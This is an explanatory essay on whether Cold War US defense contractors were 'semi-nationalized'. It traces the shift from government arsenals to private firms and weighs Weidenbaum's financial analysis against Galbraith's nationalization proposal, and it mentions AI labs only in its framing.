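# Were Cold War defense contractors semi-nationalized, and could AI labs be?

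## How did the United States come to buy its weapons from private firms?

During the Cold War the United States bought most of its weapons from private corporations such as Lockheed, General Dynamics and Boeing. Shareholders owned these companies, but for many of the largest, the government was the main customer, supplied much of the capital, and set detailed rules for how they ran their business. In the 1960s two economists, Murray Weidenbaum and John Kenneth Galbraith, argued that such companies had become private in little more than name. What they described can be called semi-nationalization, in which the government directs a privately owned firm through contracts, oversight and financing without owning its shares. The question of semi-nationalization now comes up about AI laboratories, which are private companies whose work governments increasingly regard as a matter of national security.

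The US government's reliance on private firms for weapons was still fairly new when Weidenbaum and Galbraith wrote about it. For most of its history, the government had made many of its weapons itself.

### Arsenals and navy yards

An arsenal here means a weapons factory or shipyard that the government owns and runs. Congress authorized the first ones in 1794 to end the Army's reliance on foreign gunmakers. The arsenal at Springfield, Massachusetts, had finished its first 295 muskets by the end of 1795 (Congressional Research Service, *The Arsenal Act*, 2011). Within a few years of the War of 1812, the Army had five such factories. The Navy also built up its own plants. Just before the Second World War, it had eight shipyards, a powder works in Maryland, and a gun factory in Washington, the only Navy plant that made 16-inch guns for battleships.

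*Sustaining Critical Sectors of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Watts and Harrison, 2011) reports that arsenals produced almost all of the Army's guns and ammunition, and a good share of the Navy's ships and ordnance, between 1812 and the Second World War. This was truer in peacetime than in war, when the arsenals could not keep up and the Army hired private firms for the extra output. Most of those firms went back to civilian trade once the orders stopped.

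Ordnance officers managed the Army's arsenals and skilled civilians did the work. The historian David Mindell notes in the encyclopedia entry *Procurement* that the officers could concentrate on production because they didn't have to seek sales or earn profits. Defenders of the system also valued it as a yardstick, since a government that made its own rifles knew roughly what a private maker ought to charge. Price-fixing scandals among commercial explosives makers gave the Navy its own reason to agree, and it came to rely on its powder works in Maryland. Critics called an arsenal inefficient if its costs were high and unfair competition if they were low, because it did not need to make a profit.

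In 1920 Congress wrote the preference for public production into law, requiring the Army to have its supplies made in government factories so far as these could make them "on an economical basis." The provision was still in force when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in 2011, although by then private corporations made the great bulk of the Army's equipment.

The shift to private firms began with aircraft. The Army's air arm had repair depots but no factories, and after the First World War it bought its planes from small private companies that were eager for orders. The technology changed so quickly that by the time government engineers had written specifications for a new engine, newer models had made them obsolete. The political scientist Thomas McNaugher adds in *Procurement* that the work was too exploratory to fix its cost in advance or hold a formal competition based on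 a set design. The same difficulty later arose with most major weapons.

### The war plants

In the spring of 1940, as France was falling, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 airplanes a year. American factories built fewer than 2,900 bombers and fighters in 1940 and nearly 74,000 in 1944.

Private companies did most of this work, but often in buildings they had not paid for. Many companies had little money after the Depression, and their managers remembered how military orders had vanished after 1918. So the government put up much of the capital. A federal body, the Defense Plant Corporation, built and owned factories and leased them to companies at low rent. The War Department alone sponsored 935 of these projects, according to *Forging the Sword* (Shiman and Webster 1997), a history of government-owned weapons production. The Army and Navy also set up their own plants, which contractors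 ran for a fee.

Chrysler's tank factory near Detroit is an example. Four days after the British evacuation of Dunkirk, the government asked the car company to make tanks and offered to pay for the plant. Chrysler knew nothing about tanks, but it signed a contract in August 1940, moved machinery in when the building had only three walls, and had its first tank ready the following April.

Congress had given the military services the option of running publicly funded plants themselves, but they preferred not to. According to Shiman and Webster, the services did not want to become too deeply involved in industrial affairs, and they wanted to use the managers that private industry already had. So even at the height of wartime control, when public money paid for the buildings and machinery, the government left daily management to companies.

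The war also hurt the arsenals' reputation. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport had developed the Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines. It ran eleven feet too deep on average, and both of its exploders were faulty. Submarine crews found most of these defects in combat, while the ordnance establishment ashore resisted realistic tests, and the full repair took twenty-one months. Two private firms, Bell Labs and Western Electric, designed a homing torpedo from scratch and got it into service between December 1941 and March 1943. Watts and Harrison count the episode among the reasons not to return to the arsenal system. It was only one case, and an unusually bad one, but radar, the proximity fuse and the atomic bomb supported the same conclusion. The people who understood the new science worked in universities and companies, and the ordnance bureaus often did not know what to ask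 for.

### Korea, jets and missiles

None of this made a permanent private arms industry inevitable. When the war ended, aircraft orders fell from a peak of $16 billion to $1 billion, and the car makers went back to making cars. The aircraft industry dropped from first among American industries during the war to 44th by 1948. The services kept some plants and thousands of machine tools in reserve because they assumed the next war would require another total mobilization.

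North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. President Truman chose not to mobilize the whole economy for war, so the plans for converting civilian factories were of little use. Many companies that were supposed to switch to military work had plenty of civilian customers and did not want to. Firms that already specialized in weapons took on much of the work. In September 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which let the president allocate raw materials and lend federal money to expand capacity. Aircraft output rose from 2,600 in 1949 to 12,000 in 1953.

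The aircraft companies had become readier to invest by the Korean War. During the Second World War they had paid for less than 14 percent of about $1.56 billion in emergency plant construction. During the Korean War they paid for almost three-quarters of about $1.09 billion, by Shiman and Webster's count, though the government still supplied equipment and offered generous tax write-offs. This counts against seeing the firms as mere arms of the state, because they were putting their own money into buildings in the expectation that orders would continue.

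The orders did continue. Arthur Burns, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that from 1950 on, "normalcy" for Americans included a large military establishment in constant readiness. In fiscal 1964, before the Vietnam War added much to the budget, defense spending was $54 billion, one and a half times the entire federal budget of 1948. Burns (1969) estimated in *Economic and Social Impact of the Defense Sector* that by fiscal 1967 nearly 7.5 million people, about one in ten of the country's workers, served in the armed forces or worked on defense goods and services.

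The military also began buying fewer, more complex weapons. The United States built about 35,000 heavy bombers during the Second World War, but only 744 B-52s in the 1950s and early 1960s. The emphasis shifted from mass production, which had been the strength of both the arsenals and the car makers, toward design, electronics and the management of thousands of specialized parts. This favored the large prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the government and hire subcontractors for parts of the work. It also moved the industry west, raising California's share of defense contracts from 8.7 percent in 1945 to 24 percent in 1959–60.

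The economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer estimated that by 1958 arsenals accounted for less than a tenth of the resources going into new weapons. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pushed the Army to give private contractors much of its arsenals' remaining work. The Navy closed its Washington gun factory early in the decade. Springfield, the oldest arsenal, shut in 1968 after a debacle over the M-16 rifle.

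Technology only partly explains why the United States came to buy its weapons from private firms. Nuclear warheads were as difficult to make as anything in the American stockpile, yet the government owned the plants that made them and had companies such as DuPont and Dow operate them. Difficulty was a reason to hire corporate engineers, but not by itself a reason to let corporations own the factories. Politics also mattered. Shiman and Webster describe a long-standing public dislike of government competing with private producers. That dislike could outweigh even a legal requirement. A 1934 law required at least 10 percent of naval aircraft to come from government-owned plants, but the Navy shut down production at its own aircraft factory in Philadelphia in 1945 to avoid competing with industry.

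### Contracts and negotiation

Contracts with private firms had to settle who would bear the risk of misjudging the cost of the work. The three main types of contract divide that risk differently. Suppose a new missile is expected to cost $100 million to develop, the firm is supposed to earn $7 million on top of that, and the work actually costs $120 million.

Suppose a firm expects a job to cost $100 million and to earn $7 million on it, but the job costs $120 million. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the allowed costs plus a fee. If it allows all the costs, it pays 120 + 7 = $127 million, and the firm still earns its $7 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides set the price in advance, here $107 million. The firm bears the overrun and loses 120 − 107 = $13 million. An incentive contract shares overruns and savings by a formula. If the firm's share is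 20 percent, its profit is 7 − (0.2 × 20) = $3 million, and the government pays 120 + 3 = $123 million.

A fixed price works well for boots or trucks, whose cost everybody knows, but badly for a machine that does not exist yet. Burns observed that since the Korean War contractors had been developing weapon systems "that no one as yet knew how to produce." A firm that promised one at a set price would either risk ruin or add a large cushion to its bid. A cost-reimbursement contract removes that danger but also most of the firm's reason to economize, so the buyer has to watch the spending from inside the firm. Incentive contracts were a compromise between fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts.

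The same uncertainty undercut competitive bidding, in which the government publishes a specification and the lowest qualified bid wins. A new fighter or missile had no settled specification, so officials instead compared rival designs and each company's record, then negotiated cost and terms. Companies could compete fiercely at this stage. But after the government chose a winner, development might last ten years and production years more, and by then only that company had the drawings, tools and experience. Further orders usually went to it under a sole-source contract, which the government negotiates with a single supplier without rival bids.

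Peck and Scherer argued in a 1962 study, summarized by Watts and Harrison, that a true market in advanced weapons could never exist. The projects cost too much for private firms to finance and were far more uncertain than commercial products, the market could not determine what the weapons should be like, and price competition did not work in the usual way. This slightly overstates the case, because Northrop did finance some fighters itself. In the late 1950s it developed the F-5, a light and cheap fighter, with its own funds, and more than 2,200 were eventually built. It later spent about $1.2 billion on the F-20 but built only three, because the government had decided to allow the rival F-16 to be sold abroad. Even when a firm paid to develop its own fighter, its success still depended on government decisions.

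According to figures cited in congressional hearings in 1969, military procurement was about $44 billion in fiscal 1968, and a hundred firms held 67.4 percent of it. About 60 percent was sole-source and 11.5 percent was awarded by competitive bidding, which leaves a little over a quarter that was negotiated with more than one firm in the running. McDonnell Douglas, General Dynamics and Lockheed led the ranking that Time magazine printed in *Defense* during the Vietnam War, but the top ten also included AT&T and General Motors, which could have done well without Pentagon contracts.

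### Ownership, payment and direction

In *Procurement*, McNaugher calls the specialized defense firms "quasi-socialized." The phrase is apt enough, but it doesn't distinguish between who owns a firm, who pays for it, and who directs it, and these can be different parties.

At Springfield the government owned the armory, paid for the weapons and directed the work. At the Detroit tank plant it owned the factory and paid for the tanks, while Chrysler ran the production line. At Lockheed, private shareholders owned the company and the government paid for most of what it made, but it is harder to say who directed the work. Peck and Scherer found that government officials and company managers shared many of the detailed choices about a weapon. They also found that the government exerted control by auditing its contractors' costs, which customers in ordinary markets do not do. Eberstadt (1984),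 in *Managing the War Industries*, wrote that the government participated directly in designing, developing and manufacturing private companies' products.

The government cannot always direct the firms it pays. Between the world wars the Army spent more than a decade designing its own standard trucks. The car makers insisted that their commercial models would do, lobbied against the Army's designs, and largely won. In 1937 the Army settled for modified commercial trucks. The manufacturers could resist the Army because they had millions of other customers. A company whose only large customer is the Air Force is in a weaker position, at least until it becomes the only company that can build what the Air Force needs.

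Dunn's *Defense Industry Needs New Way of Doing Business* lists a third possibility besides the state enterprise and the market firm, the regulated public utility, which private investors own and the government supervises. Defense contractors resemble utilities in some ways, but the government is also their main customer, which is not normally true of utilities.

So these companies clearly belonged, in law, to private owners. But if the government bought nearly everything a firm made, advanced much of its capital and took part in its decisions, how much did the owners and their managers still control, and did they still bear the usual risks of ownership? Weidenbaum, who had worked in the industry, looked for the answer in the companies' accounts.

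## What did Weidenbaum find inside the defense firms?

Weidenbaum's *An Exploratory Analysis of Defense/Space Companies* (1965) examined how selling to the government affected the companies themselves. Most criticism of the arms industry in the early 1960s concerned its effect on the rest of the country, through its lobbyists and its influence on the civilian economy. The study was a short working paper from Washington University in St. Louis, partly funded by NASA, one of the two government customers involved.

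### The dependence ratio

Weidenbaum began with the 35 companies that received the largest orders from the Defense Department and NASA in fiscal 1962. Each company's dependence ratio, the government's share of its business, is those orders divided by its total sales. Lockheed had $1,424.5 million in orders and $1,753.1 million in sales, so its ratio was 81 percent. General Motors had $450.4 million in orders but $14.6 billion in sales, for a ratio of 3 percent.

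General Motors received more military work than McDonnell Aircraft, but it could have lost all of its military contracts and kept making cars. McDonnell's $379.4 million of military work made up 97 percent of its sales.

| Dependence ratio | Examples (percent) |
|---|---|
| 75 or more | Republic Aviation (about 100), McDonnell (97), Grumman (92), Lockheed (81), North American Aviation (75) |
| 50 to 74 | Raytheon (70), Newport News Shipbuilding (69), Martin Marietta (67), Boeing (65), General Dynamics (65), United Aircraft (60), Douglas (58) |
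| 25 to 49 | General Tire (45), Northrop (44), Sperry Rand (40), Bendix (39), Pan American World Airways (29) |
| Under 25 | General Electric (21), IBM (9), AT&T (4), General Motors (3), Standard Oil of New Jersey (2) |

Seventeen of the companies got at least half of their sales from the two agencies. Most of them built aircraft, missiles, engines or electronics.

The ratios are rough. They leave out subcontracts, as Weidenbaum warned, so a firm that made parts for Lockheed's bombers or missiles would seem more civilian than it was. They also compare the orders a company won in the government's fiscal year with its sales in its own fiscal year, and an order might not turn into sales until much later. Still, no plausible correction would bring McDonnell's ratio close to General Motors'.

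### Six aerospace firms and six civilian ones

Weidenbaum picked six aerospace companies with ratios above 50 percent: Lockheed, McDonnell, North American, Boeing, Douglas and United Aircraft. He compared them with the companies next to them on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 500 largest manufacturers: American Can, International Harvester, Johns-Manville, National Dairy Products, National Steel and Union Carbide. The two groups had almost the same total sales in 1962, $7.5 billion and $7.6 billion.

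| | Aerospace firms | Civilian firms |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit as a share of sales | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| Sales per dollar of company-owned assets | $2.50 | $1.20 |
| Return on net worth | 13.8% | 9.2% |
| Company-owned plant and equipment as a share of sales | 7% | 26% |
| Share of profit paid out as dividends | 38% | 66% |
| Share price as a multiple of earnings | 13 | 16¼ |
| Payroll cost per employee | $7,457 | $5,770 |
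| Chief executive's average pay | $148,600 | $222,600 |
| Growth in sales over ten years | 170% | 61% |
| Average age of the firm | 39 years | 62 years |

Defense companies liked to quote the first row because a profit of 2.2 cents on each dollar of sales looks meager. But shareholders care about the return on the money they invested, and by that measure the aerospace firms did better. Weidenbaum thought this might be the most relevant comparison.

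The two measures can point in opposite directions because the return on net worth, which is the owners' investment, is the product of three ratios:

profit/net worth = (profit/sales) × (sales/assets) × (assets/net worth)

The first two are in the table, and their product is the return on all of a company's assets, whoever financed them. For the aerospace firms this is 2.2 × 2.5 = 5.5 percent, and for the civilian firms 5.2 × 1.2 = 6.2 percent. The aerospace firms' faster turnover made up for most of their thinner margin, but they still earned slightly less on their assets.

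The aerospace firms' higher return to shareholders must therefore come from the third ratio, assets to owners' money. This was about 2.5 (13.8 divided by 5.5) for the aerospace firms and 1.5 (9.2 divided by 6.2) for the civilian firms. Shareholders had financed about 40 percent of the aerospace firms' assets, compared with 68 percent of the civilian firms'. If the aerospace firms had needed as much equity per dollar of assets as the civilian firms, their return on net worth would have been about 8 percent, below the civilian figure.

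Suppose an aerospace company and a civilian company each sell $100 worth of goods. The aerospace company owns $40 of assets, including $7 of plant, and its shareholders have $16 at stake. The civilian company owns $83 of assets, including $26 of plant, and its shareholders have $57 at stake. The two use similar amounts of money from sources other than shareholders, $24 and $27. But because the aerospace company needs far fewer assets, its shareholders can supply less than a third of what the civilian company's shareholders do.

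Weidenbaum attributed the small asset base to the factories, laboratories and equipment that the government made available. The companies' sales depended on these assets, but they did not appear on the companies' books. If the aerospace shareholders had paid for another $19 of plant, enough to match the civilian company, the $2.20 profit would have been a return of only about 6 percent on $35. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because contractors with more capital tied up would have asked for higher prices, and assembling aircraft may take less machinery than making steel.

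In the working paper, Weidenbaum also calculated that the civilian firms used $1.40 of plant for each dollar of value they added to purchased materials, while the aerospace firms used 20 cents. The $1.40 figure is hard to accept as it stands. The paper puts value added at 28 percent of civilian sales, and plant was 26 percent of sales, which implies about 90 cents of plant per dollar of value added. The gap would still be very large at 90 cents.

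The aerospace firms added 33 percent of the value of their sales themselves, slightly more than the civilian firms did. This also went against a popular complaint that prime contractors earned a profit on top of their subcontractors' profits for work the subcontractors had mostly done.

### The customer or the technology?

The comparison matched the companies only by size. One group designed jets and rockets, and the other made cans, tractors, building materials, cheese, steel and chemicals. Any of the differences between the groups might therefore come from what they made rather than who they sold it to.

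This is most obvious for research. Weidenbaum estimated from industry-wide figures that research and development came to 22.5 percent of sales in the aerospace group and 4.3 percent in the civilian group. A workforce full of engineers costs more per head, which is enough to explain the higher payroll. *Manpower Utilization in Aerospace*, a law-journal article of the mid-1960s, observed that the government was increasingly buying research and development potential. A company that sells the capacity to do research will have many engineers and few heavy machines, whoever its customer is.

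The government financed about 90 percent of research in the defense and space industries, compared with 40 percent elsewhere. Nothing about aircraft technology requires that, so this comparison comes closest to showing the government's influence as a customer directly. Yet the aerospace companies also spent more of their own money on research than private industry as a whole did, 2.6 percent of sales against 1.8 percent. That is slight evidence against the idea that they had stopped taking the initiative, though some of the spending may have gone into preparing for the next government competition.

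The heads of the aerospace firms earned a third less than their civilian counterparts, even though their employees were paid more than civilian employees. Weidenbaum suggested that the government's modest salaries were holding down pay at the companies it dealt with. That could be right, but boards may have based executive pay on profits. At the margins in the table, the civilian group made roughly $395 million in profit and the aerospace group about $165 million.

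A better test would have held the technology constant. IBM and RCA, both on the list of 35, did advanced work and had dependence ratios of 9 and 21 percent, and Boeing built both bombers and airliners. With only six firms in each group and, for most measures, a single year of accounts, one unusual company could also shift an average considerably. The six aerospace firms were not purely military, since their combined military orders came to 71 percent of their combined sales. If dependence was what mattered, the averages may understate its effect.

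### One buyer who writes the rules

Weidenbaum based his case partly on the firms' accounts and partly on how their relationship with the Pentagon worked. He began the second part with the fact that the specialized firms had, in effect, one customer. The military services bought different things, but they all bought under the same legislation and the same Armed Services Procurement Regulation, the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts.

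In an ordinary market, a large buyer and a large seller negotiate terms, but the Pentagon wrote many of the terms itself and could change them. It could also cancel a contract, or review a company's profits afterward and recover what it judged excessive. A company with other customers could have declined to sell on these terms, but Weidenbaum described many of the contractors as "locked-in or captive."

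Inside the company, the rules covered financial reports, overtime, purchases from abroad, patents, pay rates and even gifts to charity. Some contractors had to adopt PERT/COST, a planning method that ties a project's schedule to its spending. Ordinary customers care about the price and quality of what they buy and rarely ask how the seller plans its work.

Weidenbaum cited a recent case in which the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had criticized a contractor for renting computers. It calculated that the government would have saved money by buying the machines and lending them to the company. The company replied that computers went out of date too quickly to be worth buying. Until then, neither side had argued about whose decision it was, but the auditors answered that the government "should have the right to manage" the equipment because it was bearing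 most of the rental cost. A supermarket's customers also pay for its refrigerators, through the price of food, but nobody concludes that they should choose the refrigerators. Under a contract that reimburses costs, however, the government pays for a particular expense and can see it.

Finally, as the government takes over these decisions, initiative and risk-bearing also move from the seller to the buyer. The government decides what new product to develop, pays for developing it, and carries the loss if the cost estimate is wrong. The company waits to hear what the government wants. Weidenbaum thought this shift had happened "to some degree."

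The claim about risk is hard to reconcile with Weidenbaum's own evidence on investors. They paid $13 for a dollar of aerospace earnings and $16.25 for a dollar of civilian earnings. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, put the aerospace companies' bonds in its lower-medium and speculative grades, and the civilian companies' bonds in higher ones. If the government had taken over the risk, investors should have found the aerospace companies unusually safe. Weidenbaum attributed the discount largely to unstable military demand and the changing fortunes of individual contractors.

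Both can be true because they concern different risks. A cost-reimbursement contract protects a company from losing money on a particular missile. It doesn't protect the company if the Pentagon cancels the missile or gives the next one to a competitor. The Pentagon had taken on much of the first risk, but shareholders still bore the second, which could destroy their investment.

Weidenbaum also acknowledged the contractors' strengths. The government's own arsenals had shrunk greatly, so it needed the companies' scientists and engineers, and a firm already working on a weapon had the usual advantage over a newcomer. The contractors therefore had a good deal of bargaining power even though the government directed them through its rules.

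Weidenbaum concluded that the defense industry was becoming regulated, in a way so unusual as "possibly to justify at times the term 'semi-nationalized.'" Unlike public utilities, defense firms had their rules set by their customer, with no independent commission before which they and the public could argue their case.

### Were the firms captive?

Weidenbaum saw the clearest sign of lost initiative in how the companies had reacted to recent cuts in military orders. They went to conferences and subscribed to studies on converting to civilian work, but they generally would not commit much of their own money until the government sent them a request for proposals. Even their main ventures outside aerospace were for public customers. One example was running centers for the Job Corps, a federal training program for young people, on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract.

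In *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (1969), Weidenbaum surveyed the contractors' attempts to put their technology to civilian use by selling to public agencies. More than two decades later, in *The Future Of The U.S. Defense Industry* (1992), he found many failed attempts to enter commercial markets and "few, if any, successes."

Boeing, one of the six supposedly captive companies, does not fit this picture. Its dependence ratio was 65 percent in fiscal 1962. By early 1968, it had adapted its military design and production skills to jet airliners, and its commercial work exceeded its war production as a result, as Weidenbaum (1968) noted in *Toward a Peacetime Economy*. He added that converting to civilian production would raise much the same problems that companies continually face in a free economy, a more optimistic view than the 1965 paper's.

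Airliners were admittedly the civilian product closest to what Boeing already made. The 1992 article attributed the failures elsewhere to defense firms' lack of knowledge about commercial products, production methods, advertising and distribution. By this explanation, the firms depended on the government whether or not it directed them. A company that has spent twenty years learning to sell to one buyer may be unable to leave, even if the buyer has never interfered in its management. That dependence does make interference easier.

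### The convergence hypothesis

In *Arms and the American economy*, Weidenbaum (1968) developed these observations into a broader theory, the "domestic convergence hypothesis." The name echoed a theory of the time that the American and Soviet economies were growing more alike. Weidenbaum argued that the same was happening within the United States between specialized defense firms and the government agencies they served. The agencies were taking on the work of entrepreneurs, such as choosing products and supplying capital, while the firms were acquiring some of the habits of a government bureau.

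This is a stronger claim than "semi-nationalized at times," and the 1965 figures cannot establish it. They show that defense companies differed from civilian companies, but showing that they resembled government agencies would have required a third column for an arsenal or a navy yard. On some measures that column would have looked nothing like the aerospace one, because an arsenal had no shareholders, dividends or profit. The average aerospace chief was poorly paid by the standards of big business but still earned far more than the President, whose salary was then $100,000.

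Convergence is also a claim about change over time, but apart from the growth rates, nearly all the 1965 figures describe a single year. If the companies had been just as different from civilian firms in 1952, they were not converging. Weidenbaum's argument about the rulebook did suggest that the rules were growing, since the government was using contracts to pursue a growing variety of social and economic aims, but the paper did not measure by how much.

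Other accounts support the hypothesis's claim about management. An essay from FEE, a foundation that promotes free markets, quotes an account in which a military service and its contractor worked almost side by side, held weekly management meetings together, and shared in practically every major decision. The essay concludes that the government controlled weapons makers in more detail than any other branch of the American economy. The industry's trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, also complained in its study *Monopsony* (1973) that the single buyer was a fundamental problem in government procurement. The industry had an interest in looser rules, so its complaint is better evidence that the rules were burdensome than that they were unnecessary.

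### Weidenbaum's remedies

Weidenbaum wanted to reverse the convergence. He thought the procurement rules had made companies behave like agencies, so he wanted the government to trim the rules, buy less bureaucratically, and let contractors manage their own operations. He also favored bringing more commercially minded companies into defense work, which would give the Pentagon more suppliers and reduce its reliance on firms that had no other business. He was still arguing for a looser relationship after the Cold War, in his book *Small Wars, Big Defense*.

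This remedy would leave spending unchecked unless the contracts also changed, because much of the oversight made up for the weak incentive to economize under cost-reimbursement contracts. The commercial companies Weidenbaum hoped to attract also did not need defense work, and many had been reluctant to take it during the Korean War.

Galbraith used Weidenbaum's research to argue for the opposite course. He argued that the government might as well own the large, specialized contractors, since they were already "really public firms," as Time's *Aerospace* quoted him.

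## Why did Galbraith want the big defense firms nationalized?

Galbraith, a Harvard economist who ran US price controls until 1943, started from a theory of how all large corporations worked, whereas Weidenbaum had started from company accounts. Galbraith set out this theory in *The New Industrial State* (1967) and came to regard the weapons makers as its clearest example.

### Planning and the technostructure

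A new car or jet engine takes a great deal of capital, many kinds of specialist, and years of work before the first sale. Galbraith argued that a company making such products cannot wait to see what the market wants. It has to plan, then try to carry out the plan by controlling its prices and costs and persuading customers to buy. Persuasion works because most customers are well off enough to be talked into buying an electric toothbrush, whereas a hungry man spends his last dollar on food whatever the advertisements say. So the decision about what to make moves from the buyer to the producer. Galbraith called the companies big enough to do this, a thousand or two at most, the "planning system."

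Galbraith thought power had also shifted within these companies, to groups of specialists. No single executive knew enough about engineering, production, finance and marketing to judge a major project, so the specialists worked out the decisions and the people at the top mostly approved them. Galbraith called the managers and specialists together the "technostructure." The Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband, in *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968), quotes his definition: "all who bring specialized knowledge, talent or experience to group decision-making." According to a 1973 review in The New York Review of Books, Galbraith held that the technostructure mainly wants security from outsiders and growth in sales. It needs enough profit to satisfy shareholders and creditors but does not try to maximize it.

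The government gets involved because companies' plans can fail. A company that backs the wrong technology can lose a lot of money, but it risks much less if the state pays for the development or guarantees a market for the result. National defense was an easy way to justify this support. In the 1970s about a third of government spending on goods and services went to defense and space, and Galbraith remarked that even conservatives did not regard this spending as socialism.

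On June 3, 1969, Galbraith made this argument at hearings on the military budget held by a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He told the members that the original decision on the modern automobile tended to come from General Motors more than from the consumer. The passage appears in *JK Galbraith and getting the wrong answers to all the right questions*, a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk.

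Galbraith thought this was clearer with weapons. Taxpayers cannot refuse to pay for a bomber the way drivers refused to buy Ford's Edsel. The contractor has to persuade only a military service and Congress, and the service often wants the new bomber as much as the company does. The company's engineers also know best what the bomber might be able to do. Galbraith later wrote that government bureaus resembled the technostructure in their staff and outlook, and tended toward a symbiosis with it.

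### The seven marks

Galbraith argued in the June testimony that a large, specialized defense contractor was private only in name. He gave seven marks of such a firm:

1. It makes nearly all its sales to the Pentagon.
2. It uses plant that the government owns.
3. It gets its working capital from progress payments, which the government makes as costs arise, before delivery.
4. It has no competitors.
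5. It takes guidance from the Pentagon on how to manage itself.
6. It follows detailed government rules in its accounting.
7. It has many former military officers on its staff.

An ordinary private company can have one or two of these marks. A parts maker may sell everything to a single car company, and a fast-food franchise follows its parent's instructions even on how long to fry potatoes. The argument depends on one firm having most of the marks.

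Government plant and progress payments are better evidence than former officers on the staff, because they replace money that shareholders would otherwise have to put up and so bear directly on whether a company is privately owned. Former officers show close contact, but they could be bringing the Air Force's views into the company or the company's views into the Air Force. The list also leaves out some of the usual signs of ownership. Shareholders still received the profits, boards of directors appointed the chief executive, and investors lost money when the Pentagon canceled a program.

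The list also partly conflicts with the theory behind it, in which the producer instructs the buyer. The fifth and sixth marks describe a buyer instructing the producer. Galbraith could hold both views because he saw the service and its contractor as two parts of one bureaucracy that wanted the same weapons. He cared less about which of them had more power than about how little say voters had over either.

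### The 75 percent rule

Galbraith proposed that a firm that had done more than 75 percent of its business with the Defense Department over five years should become a public corporation.

The rule would have covered only some of the big defense firms. By Weidenbaum's ratios for fiscal 1962, which also counted NASA's orders, Republic, McDonnell, Grumman and Lockheed were above the threshold, while Boeing and General Dynamics, at 65 percent, were below it. Averaging over five years would have kept one big order from getting a company nationalized, but managers near the threshold could still have stayed below it by buying a civilian business. McDonnell had already done something similar in 1967, for other reasons, when it merged with Douglas, which made airliners.

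Later in 1969, Galbraith explained in a New York Times article that the government would pay shareholders for their securities with US bonds, as Time reported. He claimed there would be "no real increase in public debt or liability," because the shares were valuable only on the assumption that the government would keep the companies "busy, solvent and profitable."

The arithmetic seems reasonable. Suppose a contractor earns $10 million a year and its shares cost 13 times its earnings, the average for Weidenbaum's aerospace firms. The government would issue $130 million in bonds for the shares. At 6 percent interest, it would pay bondholders $7.8 million a year and receive the $10 million in profit that had belonged to the shareholders.

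But the government would have to pay the bondholders interest whether or not the company made a profit, and if the company lost money, the government would have to cover the loss too. Galbraith answered that the government would rescue the company anyway. Investors seem to have been less sure of that, judging by the discount Weidenbaum found on aerospace shares.

### Accountability

Galbraith's main complaint was political. People who regard Lockheed as a private business see its lobbying as a company pursuing its interests and its failures as an embarrassment to private enterprise. If they regarded it as a branch of government, they could ask who authorized what it does. The reporter Indigo Olivier, writing in Compact in 2025, quotes the 1969 article's advice to conservatives who held up the contractors as models of free enterprise: "Better let the public sector have the blame; that's where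 it belongs." Saving money was not the main reason, since the bond scheme was supposed to leave public finances about where they were and none of the seven marks concerns waste.

He also thought far more was at stake than wasted money. In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith wrote that funding advanced technology on military grounds was "exceedingly dangerous" and could "cost us our existence." A country that needs a steady supply of new technical projects, and can fund them only by calling them weapons, will keep finding reasons for new weapons. So he wanted other justifications for public spending on technology as well as a different legal status for the companies.

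Nationalizing the weapons firms was part of a much larger program in Galbraith's *Economics and the Public Purpose* (1973). Elhefnawy (2012), in a review titled *Economics and the Public Purpose, by John Kenneth Galbraith*, explains that the book contrasted the planning system with the small businesses that still answered to the market. Galbraith now argued that the planning system dominated the state too. He wanted to free the state from it, beginning with Congress and the presidency, which had no fixed tie to the technostructure. He proposed nationalizing only a few industries, most notably the arms makers.

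### The same facts, the opposite remedy

Weidenbaum described nearly the same companies but wanted them to become more private. He and Galbraith disagreed about what had made them like government agencies. Weidenbaum blamed the procurement rules, which the government could relax, while Galbraith blamed the technology, which was hugely expensive, slow to develop and dependent on specialists. Changing the rules would not make a missile cheap or quick to develop. Galbraith saw the weapons makers as an advanced case of a change that was making all industrial countries, capitalist and communist, more alike, and he thought this was, on the whole, fortunate.

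Others shared Weidenbaum's alarm. At a 1975 hearing, Professor Judson of the Naval Postgraduate School warned that all the efforts to control suppliers might produce a "quasi-nationalized segment of our economy," and said that would be a terrible consequence. Acquisition Talk's *The defense industry and the road to nationalization* (2022) reprints the remark and adds that nearly every part of today's procurement system existed by then. The industrial engineer Seymour Melman went further than either economist, arguing that the Pentagon had already become the contractors' head office.

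The firms' histories support both sides in part. Boeing's success with airliners counts against the idea that technology had made the contractors permanently dependent, since an airliner needs as much capital and expertise as a bomber. But the contractors that specialized in defense mostly failed when they tried to enter civilian markets, and they would not have learned to sell to consumers just because their paperwork was reduced. Some of Galbraith's contemporaries favored a compromise in which the companies stayed private but took on public problems such as pollution and transit. Time reported that aerospace companies already did about $2.5 billion a year of business outside their field. One of them, the parts maker Rohr, had a $66.7 million contract to build cars for San Francisco's new rapid-transit system. Public work of this kind might have made the companies less dependent on the Pentagon,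 but not less dependent on government as a whole.

### Would public ownership have changed anything?

Galbraith's own theory makes it hard to argue that nationalization would change how the firms behaved. If shareholders are powerless and the technostructure decides everything, buying out the shareholders leaves the same people making the same decisions. Even the hostile reviewer in The New York Review of Books granted that Galbraith was "not naïve enough" to think nationalizing the arms makers would change much by itself.

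Nationalization would do more if Galbraith's Marxist critics were right about the corporation than if he was. Miliband argued that managers choose policy and experts work out how to carry it out, and that managers care about profit because they own shares. The chairman of General Motors held only 0.017 percent of the company, but that was worth about $3.9 million. Miliband also cited a *Fortune* article estimating that an individual or a single family had controlling ownership of about 150 of the 500 largest industrial companies. These figures cover big business in general, and the specialized contractors may have differed. But if owners and profit-minded managers did run the contractors, replacing them with public appointees would remove a motive for selling more weapons.

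Nationalizing the firms would not remove every motive for military spending. Workers would still want their jobs, generals would still want new aircraft, and members of Congress would still want factories in their districts. The government already owns its military bases, and Congress resisted closing them so stubbornly that in 1988 it let an independent commission choose which ones to close.

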